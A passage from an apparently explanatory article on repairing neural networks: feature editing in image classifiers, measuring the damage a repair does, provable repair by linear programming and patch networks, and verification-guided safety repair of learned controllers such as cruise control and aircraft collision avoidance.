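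Editing a feature that several classes share is a harder test. Flovik found one that responds to towers. Suppressing it left accuracy on churches largely unchanged, since churches have other signs, such as stained glass. But it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, apparently because the network recognizes some old, column-shaped pumps partly by this feature. Accuracy on chainsaws rose slightly. Even with a clear description of the feature, one wouldn't have predicted these effects.

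Flovik also measures how much an image's classification relies on a feature. The measure is the smallest α at which the score for the correct class, leaving out its constant, falls to zero. As long as no weight has reached zero, this is

α_crit = Σ w_j x_j / Σ |c_j| w_j x_j

where x_j is the image's value at coordinate j and w_j that coordinate's weight for the class. If the top sum is 6 and the bottom one 2, α_crit is 3. An engineer could use such a measure to choose an edit strong enough to stop the failures but too weak to affect most correct answers. This would work only if the correct answers relied on the feature much less than the failures did.

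### What a repair breaks

The damage a repair does has to be measured, but the usual measure, overall accuracy, misses part of it because corrected errors offset new ones. Suppose a network gets 9,000 of 10,000 test images right, and a repair corrects 300 errors but breaks 400 correct answers. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, from 90% to 89%, although 4.4% of the answers that were originally correct are now wrong.

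The small accuracy losses that Sun and colleagues report for SHARPEN are net figures of this kind. MINT's average change in accuracy on unrelated code also doesn't show how many correct answers each repair broke.

*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) uses a better measure called "introduced bugs", the percentage of test samples that were safe before the repair and faulty after it. For mixed neurons, also reporting this percentage separately for different kinds of input would help reveal the loss of a rare function.

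Changing only a few weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. Fu and Li (2021) point out in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that changing even one weight can affect a network's output on inputs far from the one that needed fixing.

### Repairs with a proof

A repair that only has to make a stated property hold needs no account of what any neuron represents. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate their method with a small network. For inputs x between 0 and 2, it computes

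−ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose the output has to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Changing the first neuron's incoming weight from 1 to 0.8 is enough:

| x | Original output | Repaired output | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 to −0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.8 to −0.4 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 to −0.4 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.6 | none |

The first three rows prove that the property holds for every input between 0.5 and 1.5, because the output is a straight line from 0.5 to 1 and another from 1 to 1.5, and a line stays within bounds if both its ends do. The proof doesn't cover x = 2, in the last row, where the output changes by 0.4, more than anywhere in the interval that needed repair.

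Changing a weight can also move the point where a neuron switches on. If the second neuron's incoming weight changes from 1 to 2, it computes ReLU(2x − 1) and switches on at 0.5 instead of 1. These shifts make exact repair of a large network computationally infeasible, even if the repair is limited to one layer.

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the problem by running two copies of the network. One keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The other has the repaired weights and calculates the output. If only one layer of the second copy changes, the new output for an input x is

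N′(x) = N(x) + J_x Δ

where Δ lists the changes to that layer's weights and J_x contains the derivatives of the output with respect to them. Each requirement on the output then becomes a linear inequality in Δ. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, finds the smallest Δ that satisfies them all or proves that no change to that layer can.

Someone repairing one neuron can hold all the other weights in the layer fixed, and the solver then shows whether changing that neuron is enough. They can also require the repair to preserve the neuron's other functions, if they can list inputs that represent them. In this sense repairing a mixed neuron is coherent, and whether it is possible has a definite answer for any list of requirements.

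Fu and Li note that with two copies, the repaired network's output can jump. In the example, suppose the second neuron's weight changes to 2 only in the copy that calculates the output. The neuron then stays off until x = 1 and suddenly contributes 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. In a controller, a tiny change in a sensor reading could therefore cause a sudden change in the command.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on three networks. Every repair in the table satisfied all the requirements given to the solver. The damage is the loss on other inputs. Each repair could change a whole layer, so the figures don't show how much damage repairing a single neuron would do.

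| Task | Layer changed | Damage | Improvement on similar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 752 photographs that such networks often misclassify | The one with the least damage | 5.3 points of accuracy | not measured |
| 100 digits, from clear to foggy | Second of three | 2.4 points | 42.9 points |
| 100 digits, from clear to foggy | Third of three | 5.9 points | 46.0 points |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Last of seven | 0 of 5,466 correct answers | 5,176 of 5,466 errors fixed |

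Ordinary further training on the same examples lowered accuracy on the photographs by 13.4 to 15.4 points and made 650 correct answers wrong in the aircraft task. It did better on the digits with well-chosen settings, raising accuracy on foggy images by 60.0 points while lowering it by 3.2 points elsewhere. But it couldn't guarantee the right answer for every amount of fog between a clear image and its foggy version.

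The aircraft result shows how narrow a guarantee can be. The safety property concerns a region of an ACAS Xu network's five-dimensional input space. For a network this size, the method could only handle two-dimensional slices of that space, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten slices that contained violations. A two-dimensional slice has no volume in five dimensions, so a real encounter between two aircraft will almost never lie exactly on one. The repaired network still violated the full property, with 290 errors remaining on other slices.

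Later methods change what the proof covers or the form of the repaired network. Fu and Li's REASSURE keeps the original weights and adds a small patch network for each faulty region of inputs, within which no ReLU neuron switches on or off. In one example, a network's output should stay between 0 and 2 but is 2.6 at the input (0.9, 0.9). The patch adds −(x_1 + x_2)/2 throughout that input's region, which lowers the output to 1.7. It fades to zero just outside the region, so outputs farther away are unchanged.

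The regions from the polytope view are useful for repair, because one failing input is enough to identify a region to patch. But the patch can still do harm inside that region. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* reports that REASSURE made an assistive-device controller perform significantly worse there. The paper's own method guarantees correct behaviour only on the samples used for the repair.

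Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, repair a network without a second copy or a patch. Their method changes the weights of one layer and the constants b_i of that layer and later ones. For each input in the requirements, it decides in advance which neurons should be on and adds inequalities that enforce that choice, which keeps the problem linear. These inequalities are stricter than the requirements, so if the solver finds no solution, a repair may still exist with a different set of neurons on.

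Tao and colleagues can also guarantee a property throughout a region described by its corners. This is practical for the aircraft network, where a box in the five-dimensional input space has 32 corners, but not for a digit image with 784 pixels, where a box would have 2⁷⁸⁴.

### A controller that has to stay safe

A proof about a controller's next action may not show that the controller is safe. For example, a car may be closing in on the car ahead at 10 metres per second, with brakes that can reduce this speed by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to avoid a collision. If an engineer repairs the controller so that it brakes fully at distances below 5 metres, the repair meets its requirement, but the car still crashes if it only starts braking then.

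*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives the requirements from the whole journey. Its method, ReachECO, calculates every state the system might reach, one step at a time. If any of these states is unsafe, it goes back to a step where a different action would avoid the danger. It then changes the action and checks the journey again, since the new action may lead to new states.

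Kresse and colleagues apply this to controllers that are digital circuits rather than networks of ordinary neurons. These controllers divide the possible states into cells and choose one action for each cell, so a repair can change some cells without affecting the others. On a cruise-control task, ReachECO made all five controllers provably safe for an unlimited time. When given the states that make a collision unavoidable, it changed about 8% of the controllers' behaviour. Retraining ordinary ReLU controllers with the same information until they passed verification changed about 48% of their behaviour, although the comparison is rough because the two kinds of controller differ.

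A REASSURE patch changed only 1.2% of a ReLU controller's behaviour, but Kresse and colleagues couldn't prove the patched controller safe because their verifier didn't support its new architecture. Attaching a sparse autoencoder to a controller could cause the same problem, but a repair that changes only the existing weights wouldn't.

A controller can fail verification without being faulty. In another task, a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 runs, but its controller failed verification. Changing 39 cells made it pass. The original controller may have had a rare fault that the runs missed, or the verifier may have included states that the car could never reach.

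An engineer could combine these methods to repair a neural-network controller. The verifier would find where and when the controller has to act differently, and linear programming would look for a change to a suspicious neuron that produces those actions and preserves others the engineer has listed. The verifier would then check the whole journey again. If no change to that neuron meets every requirement, the engineer could let the solver change more of the layer, still without knowing what any of its neurons represent.
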